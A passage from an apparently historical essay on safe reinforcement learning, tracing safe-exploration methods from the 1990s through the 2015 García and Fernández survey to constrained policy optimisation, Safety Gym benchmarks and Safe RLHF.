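The rover without a safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. One that planned with the uncorrected average world did as badly, even with a nominal requirement of 98%. Some caution therefore helps exploration, because a rover that strands itself early stops learning. Among the cautious rovers, safety and exploration were in conflict as usual, and the one with the loosest requirement learned by far the most.

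The 98% guarantee applies only to each plan separately, because the algorithm treats the rover's current position as the new home each time the rover replans. Small risks can therefore accumulate over thousands of plans.

An agent can also do damage and still be able to return. In the simulated turbine, cutting the fuel always quietens the humming eventually, so an agent can raise the humming to 59 and still get back. This counts as safe under the condition unless the designer adds a "broken" state with no way out. Moldovan and Abbeel do note that their framework can include other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a set of states the designer has declared safe.

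### What somebody has to know in advance

By 2012 researchers in Munich, Madrid and Berkeley had all published papers with "safe exploration" or its German equivalent in the title. Moldovan and Abbeel cited Hans and colleagues, and García and Fernández cited both. They still had no common test problem, and each group defined safety differently. But all three methods depend on prior knowledge:

| | Hans and colleagues | García and Fernández | Moldovan and Abbeel |
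|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer supplies | A safe starting state, a reward limit that marks damage, and a safe controller or a teacher's records | A safe teacher, a measure of distance between states, and a noise level | A probability distribution over how the environment might behave |
| How the agent judges a new step | Predicted lowest reward on the way back | Distance from known states | Probability of returning home |
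| What goes wrong if the knowledge is wrong | The agent accepts an action that leads to damage | The teacher takes over too late or acts unsafely | The stated probability of return is false |

This dependence is unavoidable because, as García and Fernández point out, an agent without prior knowledge must visit a dangerous state before it can label it as dangerous. For example, two turbines might behave identically up to fuel 0.5, but going above 0.5 destroys the first and is fine for the second. An agent that knows nothing else must either risk destroying the first turbine or give up the extra power of the second. Better algorithms can't change this, because the data collected up to 0.5 is the same for both turbines.

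Prior knowledge helps by linking what the agent has seen to what it hasn't. Hans and colleagues assume that similar states have similar lowest rewards. García and Fernández assume that similar actions in similar states have similar effects, but concede that this may not hold everywhere. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that the agent must be able to learn about an action before taking it, as when the rover sees a cliff before driving over it. They therefore let uncertainty in different places be correlated.

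Later researchers mostly changed what the designer has to know. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives a similar guarantee that the agent can return, with less computation and also for a simulated rover, but the agent has to start from points already known to be safe. In *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2018), Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues dropped the need for a safety function that covers the whole environment. For a real machine, the choice between such methods therefore depends largely on whether the engineer already has a trustworthy controller, a reasonable model, or sensors that detect danger from a distance.

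## The 2015 survey, and why the field had not formed earlier

By the end of 2013, researchers had several working methods for safe exploration and two decades of work on risk, but no overview of either. García and Fernández submitted one to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that December, and the journal published it in August 2015. The 44-page survey sorts the methods into two branches by what each method changes.

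Methods in one branch change the objective to a worst-case, risk-sensitive or constrained criterion, or occasionally to a measure borrowed from finance. Methods in the other branch keep the usual objective and change how the agent explores. Most of these rely on outside knowledge. A teacher's examples may give the agent its initial estimates, demonstrations may supply a model, or a teacher may give advice during learning. In the few remaining methods, the agent learns a measure of risk itself and uses it to guide exploration.

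Gehring and Precup's method from 2013 belongs to that small group. The agent tracks how predictable each action is with a quantity called controllability:

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\left(|\delta| + C(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error and $\alpha'$ is a step size, so $C$ settles at minus the average size of the error. The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + w\,C(s,a)$, where $w$ sets how much predictability counts. If each day is a separate decision, the ambitious turbine policy has an average error of about 20, and the agent switches to the cautious policy once $w$ exceeds roughly 0.094. But until the first wreck the ambitious policy is perfectly predictable, so the agent runs it. García and Fernández make the same objection to the whole group, because the agent has to learn the risk before it can avoid it.

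Sorting methods by mechanism separates some that solve the same problem. Geibel and Wysotzki limited the probability of failure, and the title of their 2005 paper ends with "control under constraints", but García and Fernández place their method under the risk-sensitive criterion because the algorithm weighs value against risk. They list Moldovan and Abbeel's rover method under the constrained criterion, although its purpose was exploration. They acknowledge some of this overlap, noting that Gehring and Precup's method would change branches if controllability became a constraint.

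### Counting the thirty entries

The survey's main comparison covers 30 methods. The counts below date each method by the earliest paper listed for it.

| Group | Methods | Begun before 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case criterion | 2 | 2 |
| Risk-sensitive criterion | 4 | 4 |
| Constrained criterion | 4 | 1 |
| Initial knowledge | 5 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 2 | 1 |
| Teacher advice | 11 | 6 |
| Risk-directed exploration | 2 | 1 |
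| Total | 30 | 18 |

Eight of the methods date from 2004 to 2007 and twelve from 2008 to 2013, an average of two a year in both periods. These dates show no surge of new work after the Siemens group stated the safe exploration problem in 2008, though a selective list could easily miss one.

The largest share, 18 of the 30, uses outside knowledge. García and Fernández acknowledge that some methods in the survey were not created for risky tasks, and that most of those are in this group. They had been blunter in their 2012 paper, observing in a review of work with teachers that "no explicit definition of risk is ever given".

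In Clouse's 1997 method, for example, the learner asks a teacher for help when its best and worst actions have similar estimated values. This detects uncertainty about which action is best, but not danger. A turbine controller that wrongly rated high power far above its other options would never ask for help. Another entry in the survey gives natural-language advice to simulated soccer players, and one of the four risk-sensitive entries is a program that teaches itself the board game Abalone.

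García and Fernández partly assembled the field after the fact. This approach works well in a survey for engineers, who need to know what works, whatever its inventor intended. But it makes the survey weaker evidence that a community existed, because many of the researchers it covers would not have described their work as safety research.

The survey also understates how much work had been done on constraints. Its reference list leaves out Gabor and colleagues' work on ranked objectives, Borkar's 2005 algorithm with an adjustable multiplier, Bhatnagar's extension of it, and Uchibe and Doya's work with robots. It includes a 1992 report by Altman but not his 1999 book. In their 2012 paper, García and Fernández had divided "the field of safe reinforcement learning" into three trends, based on the variability of the return, error states and teachers, with no trend for constraints.

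In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández considered the constrained criterion an intuitively natural solution to safe exploration, because the agent explores only among policies that satisfy the constraints. But they found many of these problems computationally intractable and the thresholds hard to choose. Their praise is too generous, because the agent has to learn the costs before it can tell which policies satisfy the constraints. They partly acknowledge this when they list, as a drawback, that constrained methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

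### A phrase without its source

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning by the problems it applies to, those where it is "important to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". The same ten words appear in the introduction to Perkins and Barto's 2002 paper on Lyapunov functions, which the survey doesn't cite. Perkins and Barto end the sentence by asking that the constraints hold "at all times", while García and Fernández ask that they hold during learning, deployment or both.

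The opening of García and Fernández's 2012 paper also resembles that of Perkins and Barto's Lyapunov paper. Perkins and Barto observed that practitioners were "paying increasing attention" to the reliability and safety of solutions to sequential decision problems, and cited work from 1994 to 2001. García and Fernández made nearly the same observation in nearly the same words, but cited four papers from 2002 to 2011. The published record doesn't show whether they had read the Lyapunov paper and lost track of it or had met its wording somewhere else.

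It is an odd paper to miss. It had "safe reinforcement learning" in its title and appeared in the same journal as the survey. García and Fernández even cite a 2002 technical report by Rosenstein and Barto, from the same university, and Perkins and Barto thank Rosenstein in their acknowledgments. In that report, the agent's action is a weighted average of its own choice $a_E$ and a teacher's choice $a_T$:

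$$a = k\,a_E + (1-k)\,a_T$$

Barto had used a blend of the same form in 1994 for the robot that mixes two safe controllers. The survey also leaves out that paper and those by Weld and Etzioni, Schneider, and Gordon. All five missing papers concern the safety of an agent's actions, and four of them are the ones Perkins and Barto had cited as signs of growing interest.

### Who cited whom

The reference lists of four papers show where later work did not cite earlier work. A dash means that the earlier work didn't yet exist or is the paper itself.

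| Citing paper | Singh and colleagues, 1994 | Heger, 1994 | Neuneier and Mihatsch | Geibel | Perkins and Barto, 2002 | Hans and colleagues, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto, 2002 | yes | no | yes | no | – | – |
| Hans and colleagues, 2008 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
| Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| García and Fernández, 2015 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

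Researchers stayed aware of work on risk from 1994 to 2015, with one gap, but after 2002 they overlooked work on restricting an agent to safe actions. In 2008, Hans and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, apprenticeship learning was the only other approach that explicitly covered exploration in safety-critical environments. However, Singh and colleagues had raised the issue 14 years earlier, and Perkins and Barto had proved theorems about it.

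Moldovan and Abbeel wrote that safe exploration had been the focus of "a large number of articles". They cited recent control engineering on linear systems with bounded disturbances, robust planning and Altman's book, but none of the earlier learning algorithms for handling risk.

Some of these gaps carried over into later work. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues started a systematic literature search from eleven papers they called foundational. Ten of these predate the 2015 survey, and it cites at least nine of the ten. The eleven include neither Perkins and Barto nor Hans and colleagues. Researchers still cite the 2015 survey as a general reference, for example in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

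### Cheap failures

One explanation for the late start is that reinforcement learning first succeeded on problems where safety was either irrelevant or easy to achieve. Perkins and Barto made this point in 2002, citing impressive results in backgammon, job-shop scheduling, elevator dispatching and option pricing.

If that is right, researchers working with real machines should have worried about safety during learning before everyone else, and to a fair extent they did. The Stanford group had already lost a helicopter when it proposed giving up deliberate exploration, and the Siemens group turned to the problem when it wanted to move from simulated turbines to real ones. Singh and colleagues are an exception, because their robot was simulated.

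Few people felt any urgency before 2008 because failures did little harm, but that can't explain why many more did ten years later, when most failures still did little harm. This explanation suggests that the field would grow once reinforcement learning left the simulator. But Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that most applications were "merely simulations that do not take safety into account", even though the field's growth was well under way.

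García and Fernández saw the problem as urgent for a different reason. They expected robots to become more common, and warned that heavy optimisation in a simulator tends to exploit whatever the simulator has simplified, so a policy can look excellent in simulation and then fail on the real robot. People who train only in simulation therefore have a reason to care about safety, though mostly that of the finished policy.

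### Scattered communities

Control theorists, operations researchers, planners and machine learning researchers all worked on parts of the problem, often without reading each other's work. Perkins and Barto complained that it was "a mistake to ignore" the tools of control theory. They pointed to Kretchmar's 2000 doctoral thesis, which combined reinforcement learning with robust control to learn safely in partly unknown systems. García and Fernández cite neither that thesis nor the control papers that Moldovan and Abbeel relied on.

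Disciplinary boundaries can't fully explain why the field hadn't formed earlier, however. Geibel presented his work on bounded risk at the 2001 International Conference on Machine Learning, where Perkins and Barto presented an early version of their Lyapunov method. The two papers are about 250 pages apart in the proceedings. Perkins and Barto didn't mention Geibel in the journal article they submitted that December. Seven years later, Hans and colleagues cited Geibel's conference paper but not Perkins and Barto's.

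Much of this may be explained by how few people were involved. Perkins and Barto credit Sascha Engelbrecht with starting their line of research while he was a postdoc associated with their laboratory. Perkins completed his thesis on the subject in 2002. When only two or three people work on a subject, the work can end because one of them finishes a degree. This explanation is partly conjecture, but it fits the citations better than a barrier between disciplines does.

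### Too many meanings of "safe"

The survey compares 30 methods and lists about 16 forms of risk among them, including the variance of the return, error states, unfamiliar states and a human teacher's judgement. García and Fernández thought this variety made it hard to design a common test problem, because methods with different safety objectives produce different safe policies. On the feed tank, for example, a constant outflow counts as safe if risk means variance, but it may well make the tank overflow.

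Disagreement about definitions can't have prevented the field from forming, because it continued long after the field had formed, though it probably delayed common tests. Gu and colleagues list five definitions of safety. Four come from the Oxford dictionary, Wikipedia, Hans and colleagues, and Moldovan and Abbeel, and the fifth requires an agent to act as people want.

A year later, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues still found no general definition of risk in the literature and proposed their own. They separate domain risk, which comes from randomness in the environment, from exploration risk, which comes from bad outcomes the agent hasn't yet learned about. If nothing in the environment is random, a hole in the ground is an exploration risk but not a domain risk, since an agent with enough experience can always walk around it. The turbine simulation has no domain risk by this definition,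 although a controller with too little experience can easily wreck the machine.

### Algorithms that did not scale

The early criteria largely lacked model-free algorithms in 1994, but this was no longer true by 2013. Nine of the ten methods in the survey that change the objective are model-free. The problem was scale. Researchers had applied six of the ten only to small, discrete sets of states and actions, and only one, the variance-limited method of Castro and colleagues, to large or continuous sets of both.

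This explanation best fits the timing of the later growth. Gu and colleagues describe deep safe reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks on large continuous problems, as relatively new, while research on constrained problems with small tables or linear models was already substantial. Once neural networks could handle large continuous problems, researchers could add a safety condition to algorithms that already worked.

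Poor scaling explains why the subject stayed small, but not why people working on it in 2008 had not heard of work from 2002. The rest of reinforcement learning had the same limits, yet it had a standard textbook by 1998. The limits were also less severe in work on exploration, where both demonstration methods, both helicopter competition entries and three of the teacher-advice methods already handled large or continuous sets of both states and actions. That work was no better connected than the rest of the subject.

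### Two rival dates

The best case for dating the field to 2002 rests on more than the name and the symposium. Perkins and Barto wrote of "increasing interest in issues of safe agent design" within reinforcement learning, and had enough related work to compare their method with six others. They knew which of these came with guarantees. They also defined possible properties of a safe agent precisely enough to prove theorems about them. Two doctoral theses on the subject, Kretchmar's and Perkins's, appeared within three years. On this view, the field existed but later researchers forgot it, which is why Hans and colleagues had to define the problem again.

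The weakness is that so much of this work came from one place. Two of the six comparisons are with work that Barto's colleague Roderic Grupen co-wrote, one of them with Barto himself. Perkins and Barto also missed Heger and Geibel. A group with a name, a method and a few others with similar aims looks more like a research programme than a field.

The main evidence for a date after 2015 is the number of papers published. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues searched six digital libraries and found 418 papers published between January 2017 and August 2022. They kept 72 that proposed or extended a method, tested it and met their other criteria. Two of these date from 2017, nine from 2018, ten from 2019, 14 from 2020, 22 from 2021 and 15 from the first eight months of 2022. They started the search in 2017 partly because earlier years had fewer applied papers that modelled safety explicitly. In 2022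 Gu and colleagues still described the study of safe reinforcement learning algorithms as in its early stages.

These counts are good evidence that the field grew, but weaker evidence of when it began. The search excluded everything before 2017, so the rise can't be compared with earlier years, and reinforcement learning as a whole was growing too. Anyone who dates the field this late also has to explain how García and Fernández could refer to "the field of safe reinforcement learning" in 2012 and fill a long survey before the growth began.

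Citations suggest a date between the two. From 2008 the work is continuously linked: Moldovan and Abbeel build on Hans and colleagues, and García and Fernández discuss both. Before that, risk and safe actions were separate lines of work, which Perkins and Barto brought together in their introduction but which then separated again. Researchers after 2002 therefore forgot one line of work within the field, a valuable one because it had proofs about the learner's behaviour from its first step. The survey connected most of the rest in 2015, a few years before there was a large audience for it.

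## How the constrained criterion became the standard, 2016 to 2026

García and Fernández listed only four constrained methods among the 30 in their 2015 survey. In 2018, Chow, Nachum and colleagues still wrote in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that constrained Markov decision processes "have not been very popular in RL". By 2024, surveys described the constrained approach as prevalent. Much of the change came from a few researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI, who combined constraints with deep learning and then built the tests that other groups adopted.

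### Safe exploration in *Concrete Problems*

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to changed conditions. They called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of these.

Engineers usually tried to prevent accidents by hard-coding safe behavior. For example, they might program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground, overriding its learned policy. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them. They doubted that anyone could list every way for an agent to damage a power grid.

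Nothing in their overview suggests that constraints were about to become the standard. Their list of approaches begins with risk-sensitive criteria, which they noted nobody had yet tested with deep neural networks. They mention constraints only briefly, when discussing exploration within known safe bounds. They also asked for a broad set of test environments with different kinds of pitfalls, because an agent could overfit to the dangers specific to a single helicopter or Mars rover simulation.

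### A constrained step for neural networks

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) set out to train neural networks under a cost limit and keep every intermediate policy within or close to that limit. Two of the four had worked on related problems. Pieter Abbeel had co-written the Mars rover paper, and Aviv Tamar had helped develop the method that limits the variance of the return. Siemens, whose engineers had earlier posed the safe exploration problem, helped fund the work.

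Their algorithm, CPO, extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which John Schulman, another of the *Concrete Problems* authors, had published with colleagues in 2015. A neural network policy can collapse after one bad update, so TRPO lets the action probabilities change only slightly each time. It measures the change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. CPO adds a limit on cost to each of these small steps:

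1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ for 50,000 to 100,000 time steps and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action, $A(s,a)$ for reward and $A_C(s,a)$ for cost. This is how much the expected total changes if the agent takes that action once and then goes back to the current policy.
3. Among the policies close to the current one, look for the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit $d$:

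$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\left[A(s,a)\right]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]\le d\\
& \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta
\end{aligned}$$

4. Solve an easier version of this problem, in which reward and cost change linearly with the network's parameters $\theta$. With $g$ and $b$ for the gradients of reward and cost, $H$ for the curvature of the KL divergence and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ for the current excess cost, it reads:

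$$\max_\theta\; g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

5. Check the proposed step against the recorded data, and shorten it until the estimates satisfy both limits.
6. If no step of the permitted size would bring the cost within its limit, ignore the reward and take the step that lowers the cost fastest.

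Here $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$, and the states come from the current policy's data throughout.

In the earlier problem with actions A and B, playing A with probability $p$ gives an expected reward of $4+6p$ and an expected cost of $p$, which may be at most 0.3. If $p$ starts at 0.2 and $\delta=0.01$, the value used in the experiments, the first update can raise $p$ by about 0.057. The second could take it past 0.31, but the cost constraint stops it at exactly 0.3. If $p$ starts at 0.5, two recovery steps bring it down to about 0.36, and the third update reaches 0.3.

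### How much the bound guarantees

The two-action problem has only one state, so CPO's prediction of the cost is exact. In larger problems, a new policy also changes which states the agent visits. For example, a turbine policy that raises the fuel slightly more often may look harmless in the recorded states but lead to louder states that the data barely cover.

Achiam and colleagues bound this error in three steps. First, the true change in cost equals the average cost advantage over the states that the new policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. Second, if two policies differ in their action probabilities by an average of $D$ (the total variation distance), the distributions of states they visit differ by at most $2\gamma D/(1-\gamma)$. Third, $D$ is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ when the KL divergence is at most $\delta$. Together these give

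$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state.

With the experimental settings of $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, the bound's second term is about 5,629 times $\epsilon_C$. In one task the limit was 10, and each step cost at most 1 before any safety margin, so no policy could have a discounted cost above 200. The bound is therefore informative only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.034. It also assumes an exact solution to the problem in step 3, whereas the working algorithm uses samples and linear approximations. The theorem explains why small steps help, but the evidence that CPO keeps costs near the limit has to come from experiments.

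### Circles, apples and bombs

Achiam and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a circle but has to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and has to avoid bombs. The simplest version of Gather had two apples worth 10 each and eight bombs, and the limit allowed the agent to hit an average of about one bomb per ten episodes. The agents were a point that slides around, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid.

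Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the cost limits, which confirmed that the constraints mattered. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all the tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the two tasks with the point agent.

Fixed penalties were hard to set. In a task where a simulated ant ran in a circle, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced a policy with very high costs, while a penalty of 5 produced one that earned no reward. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) effectively recalculates the penalty at every update.

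In most of the tasks, CPO also had a safety margin. A second network predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO added this prediction to the cost. The main results use this stricter cost, which is the one CPO constrained. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO came close to satisfying the limit even without the margin.

### Letting the multiplier learn

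The main competitor, primal-dual training, was much simpler. It uses the multiplier $\lambda$ that Borkar had analysed in 2005, which rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it.

In the two-action problem, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 5, each update adds the excess cost to it, and the agent always switches fully to the better action. Action A is better when $\lambda$ is below 6, and action B is better when $\lambda$ is above 6.

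| Update | $\lambda$ before | Agent plays | Cost minus limit | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | A | +0.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5.7 | A | +0.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | B | −0.3 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 6.1 | B | −0.3 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | A | +0.7 | 6.5 |

In the long run the agent plays A in three updates out of ten, so its average cost meets the limit exactly. But whenever it plays A, its cost is more than three times the limit. A neural network changes more gradually, which reduces the swings but doesn't necessarily remove them.

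The multiplier's starting value and step size matter too. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and each update adds only 0.01 times the excess, an agent that always plays A needs 858 updates before B becomes the better choice. Achiam and colleagues used this step size in their comparison, although their tasks had different scales. Their primal-dual agents usually ended up within the limit but often exceeded it during training. The ant, for example, roughly satisfied its constraint until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and its costs rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up. Starting the point agent's multiplier at 1,000 kept its costs within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

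### A cost budget for every state

Chow and colleagues also wanted safety throughout training, and they turned to Lyapunov functions. They credit Perkins and Barto with first using these functions in reinforcement learning, so at least one group had rediscovered that line of work by 2018.

Perkins and Barto's function falls as the system approaches a target, and a designer has to invent it. In the new method, $L(s)$ is a budget for the cost still to come from state $s$, and the algorithm computes it from a policy that already satisfies the limit. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state,

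$$c(s)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\le L(s)$$

and the budget at the start, $L(s_0)$, is at most $d$. In words, the cost now plus the expected budget afterwards may not exceed the present budget. If this holds everywhere, the expected total cost can't exceed $d$. The method thus replaces one limit on the whole run with a separate condition in each state, which dynamic programming can handle.

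Suppose a robot's existing policy runs over two obstacles on an average trip of 60 moves, and the limit is five. The simplest version of the method spreads the three spare units evenly over the trip, so in each state the new policy may use up to 0.05 units more than the old one. The new policy also stays within the limit, so the next round can start from it.

If the calculations are exact, every policy in this sequence is safe and at least as good as the one before. Chow and colleagues prove that the method can find the best policy only if the starting policy is close enough to it, a condition that is hard to check.

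They tested versions with neural networks on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles. Once their agents found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe. The Lagrangian agents broke the limit more often during training and often earned less, even with multipliers chosen by an extensive search. But their own agents started from random policies in these tests, so they had to become safe first, and the guarantee didn't cover that stage.

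### The case for a standard

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. They argued mainly that a designer should specify the task and the safety requirement separately, because with a single reward the designer can't work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. They added that even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't ensure safety during training.

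Proponents of the constrained criterion point out that safety engineers already work with constraints when they identify hazards and keep the system away from them. A constraint also reflects that a requirement can be fully met. Once a machine is safe enough, lowering the cost further brings no meaningful benefit, but a penalty keeps rewarding further reductions.

These arguments are strong against a single fixed reward but weaker as a case for constraints during learning. Ray and colleagues concede that the formalism doesn't by itself provide a way to explore within the constraints.

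They also reject two older approaches. Worst-case and variance criteria mix safety with task performance because they use only the return. This objection doesn't apply to risk measures on a separate cost, which they mention as possible constraints. The other approach, requiring that an agent always be able to go back to earlier states, rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

Ray and colleagues spend more time on an objection from researchers who worry that agents will pursue badly specified goals. A designer who can write the wrong reward can also write the wrong cost, so constraints may only move the problem. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They conjecture, plausibly but without testing it, that learned costs would transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever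 a robot is building.

### Safety Gym

The same paper introduced Safety Gym, which OpenAI's *Safety Gym* release post (2019) presents as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints "while training". Its three simulated robots are a point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each can move to a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty, making 18 constrained environments. Nine more environments have no hazards and are used to check whether an agent can do the task at all.

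The robots have to avoid hazardous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Safety Gym partly meets the request in *Concrete Problems*, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, also worked on it. But the paper had asked for abstract catastrophes as well as physical ones, and Safety Gym's dangers are all physical.

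Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1. In the experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit on average cost per episode was 25. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final policy's return, its cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and of PPO, a simpler method that also limits the size of policy updates. The averages over all 18 tasks are below, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 on each measure.

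| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The simple Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit, but CPO did not. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the 2017 result, which came from work Achiam also led. They attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and conclude that the new tasks are harder.

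The comparison has some weaknesses. Each result rests on three random seeds, the researchers tuned the settings by hand, and CPO ran without the failure predictor that had given it a safety margin in 2017. The comparison is fairly good evidence that CPO's theorem doesn't ensure safety in practice, but weaker evidence that adjustable multipliers are better in general.

The Lagrangian agents also gave up most of the reward. With Doggo, PPO with a multiplier had a scaled return of 0.0 and TRPO with a multiplier had 0.05. An agent that hardly does its task can easily stay within a cost limit. CPO had a scaled return of 0.55 with Doggo but exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

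The point and car agents trained for ten million steps, so even a run that met the average cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps throughout training could include 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues admit that model-free methods without a memory of past experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

Although researchers had adopted constraints to make exploration safe, later benchmarks often stopped measuring safety during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that many of them compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy.

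### Shared software

Researchers kept working on both approaches. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel used a PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering, to adjust the multiplier. The controller responds to the current excess cost and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated excess, which helps dampen the swings. CPO also remained in use, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on its update.

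In 2023, Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University rebuilt Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium, using newer simulation software and adding multi-agent tasks and tasks for agents that rely on camera images. Their library OmniSafe supplies ready-made versions of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) also builds on Safety Gym.

Software for safe reinforcement learning mostly supports one kind of constraint, a limit on expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), list 46 representative works under seven types of constraint and note which libraries include them. OmniSafe covers 12 of the 46, and ten of those limit expected total cost. The other two require the total cost to stay within its limit on every run. A newcomer can therefore compare algorithms most easily with a limit on expected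 cost.

### Why constraints won

Deep policy gradient methods explain better than theory why the constrained criterion became standard when it did. Altman's book had been available since 1999, and operations researchers had used the main ideas for decades before that, so the theory can't explain the timing. Deep policy gradient methods could train large neural networks on continuous tasks, and they needed little modification to handle a cost. An engineer can use the same data to learn which actions raise the reward and which raise the cost, and mainly has to train a second value network.

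Expected costs are also easier to handle mathematically than some of the alternatives. As Wachi and colleagues point out, when rewards and costs have the same discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of the two is the same weighted sum of their separate values. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward at every step therefore gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which any standard algorithm can try to solve. Variance doesn't add up in this way. But this advantage was also known before 2016, since Geibel and Wysotzki had used it in 2005.

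Much of the constrained criterion's appeal to engineers probably comes from keeping reward and cost in separate units. An engineer can explain and check a limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, while a penalty of 5 per unsafe step means little until training is over. A human still has to select the limit, as Ray and colleagues note.

Shared benchmarks then reinforced the choice. Safety Gym reports cost separately from reward, which suits constrained methods but offers little to methods based only on the spread of the return. Achiam, one of its designers, had already led the work on CPO, so the benchmark's design was not independent evidence for the constrained criterion over its competitors. With different designers, the standard tests might well have favoured another criterion. Still, Safety Gym gave researchers the common test problems that work on risk and safe exploration had lacked since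 the 1990s, and that alone would have attracted many of them.

### How dominant it is

Wachi and colleagues consider the constrained approach prevalent, as do Kushwaha and colleagues. Wachi and colleagues also describe a limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular formulations, and 22 of the 46 works in their table use it.

Both surveys cover constrained methods by design, so their tables can't show how many researchers use something else. The available software and the change in how people define the field make the claim more convincing. Safety constraints were optional in García and Fernández's definition, but Kushwaha and colleagues' definition always includes them.

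Expected total cost is a popular criterion, but of the 17 works on it in Wachi and colleagues' table that learn by interacting with the environment, only one has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. The table lists no theoretical guarantee of safety for CPO, either during training or after it, although CPO had seemed to promise one. By contrast, nine of the ten works that require every step to be safe have a guarantee that covers training.

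Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts safe reinforcement learning in the same part as multi-agent learning and hierarchical control. The subject has thus become a normal textbook topic, though this is better evidence of its standing than of which criterion prevails.

### Helpful and harmless as reward and cost

Constrained learning also has a very different use in training language models. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. With a single score, the people comparing answers must weigh usefulness against harm. If someone asks how to make a poison, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer.

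In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which Wachi and colleagues single out as representative, Josef Dai and colleagues had people compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model. The language model is then trained to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost rises when the model's answers are too harmful and falls when they are safe enough.

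*Safe RLHF* uses primal-dual training with a learned cost, much as Ray and colleagues had suggested four years earlier. Jiaming Ji worked on both *Safe RLHF* and OmniSafe.

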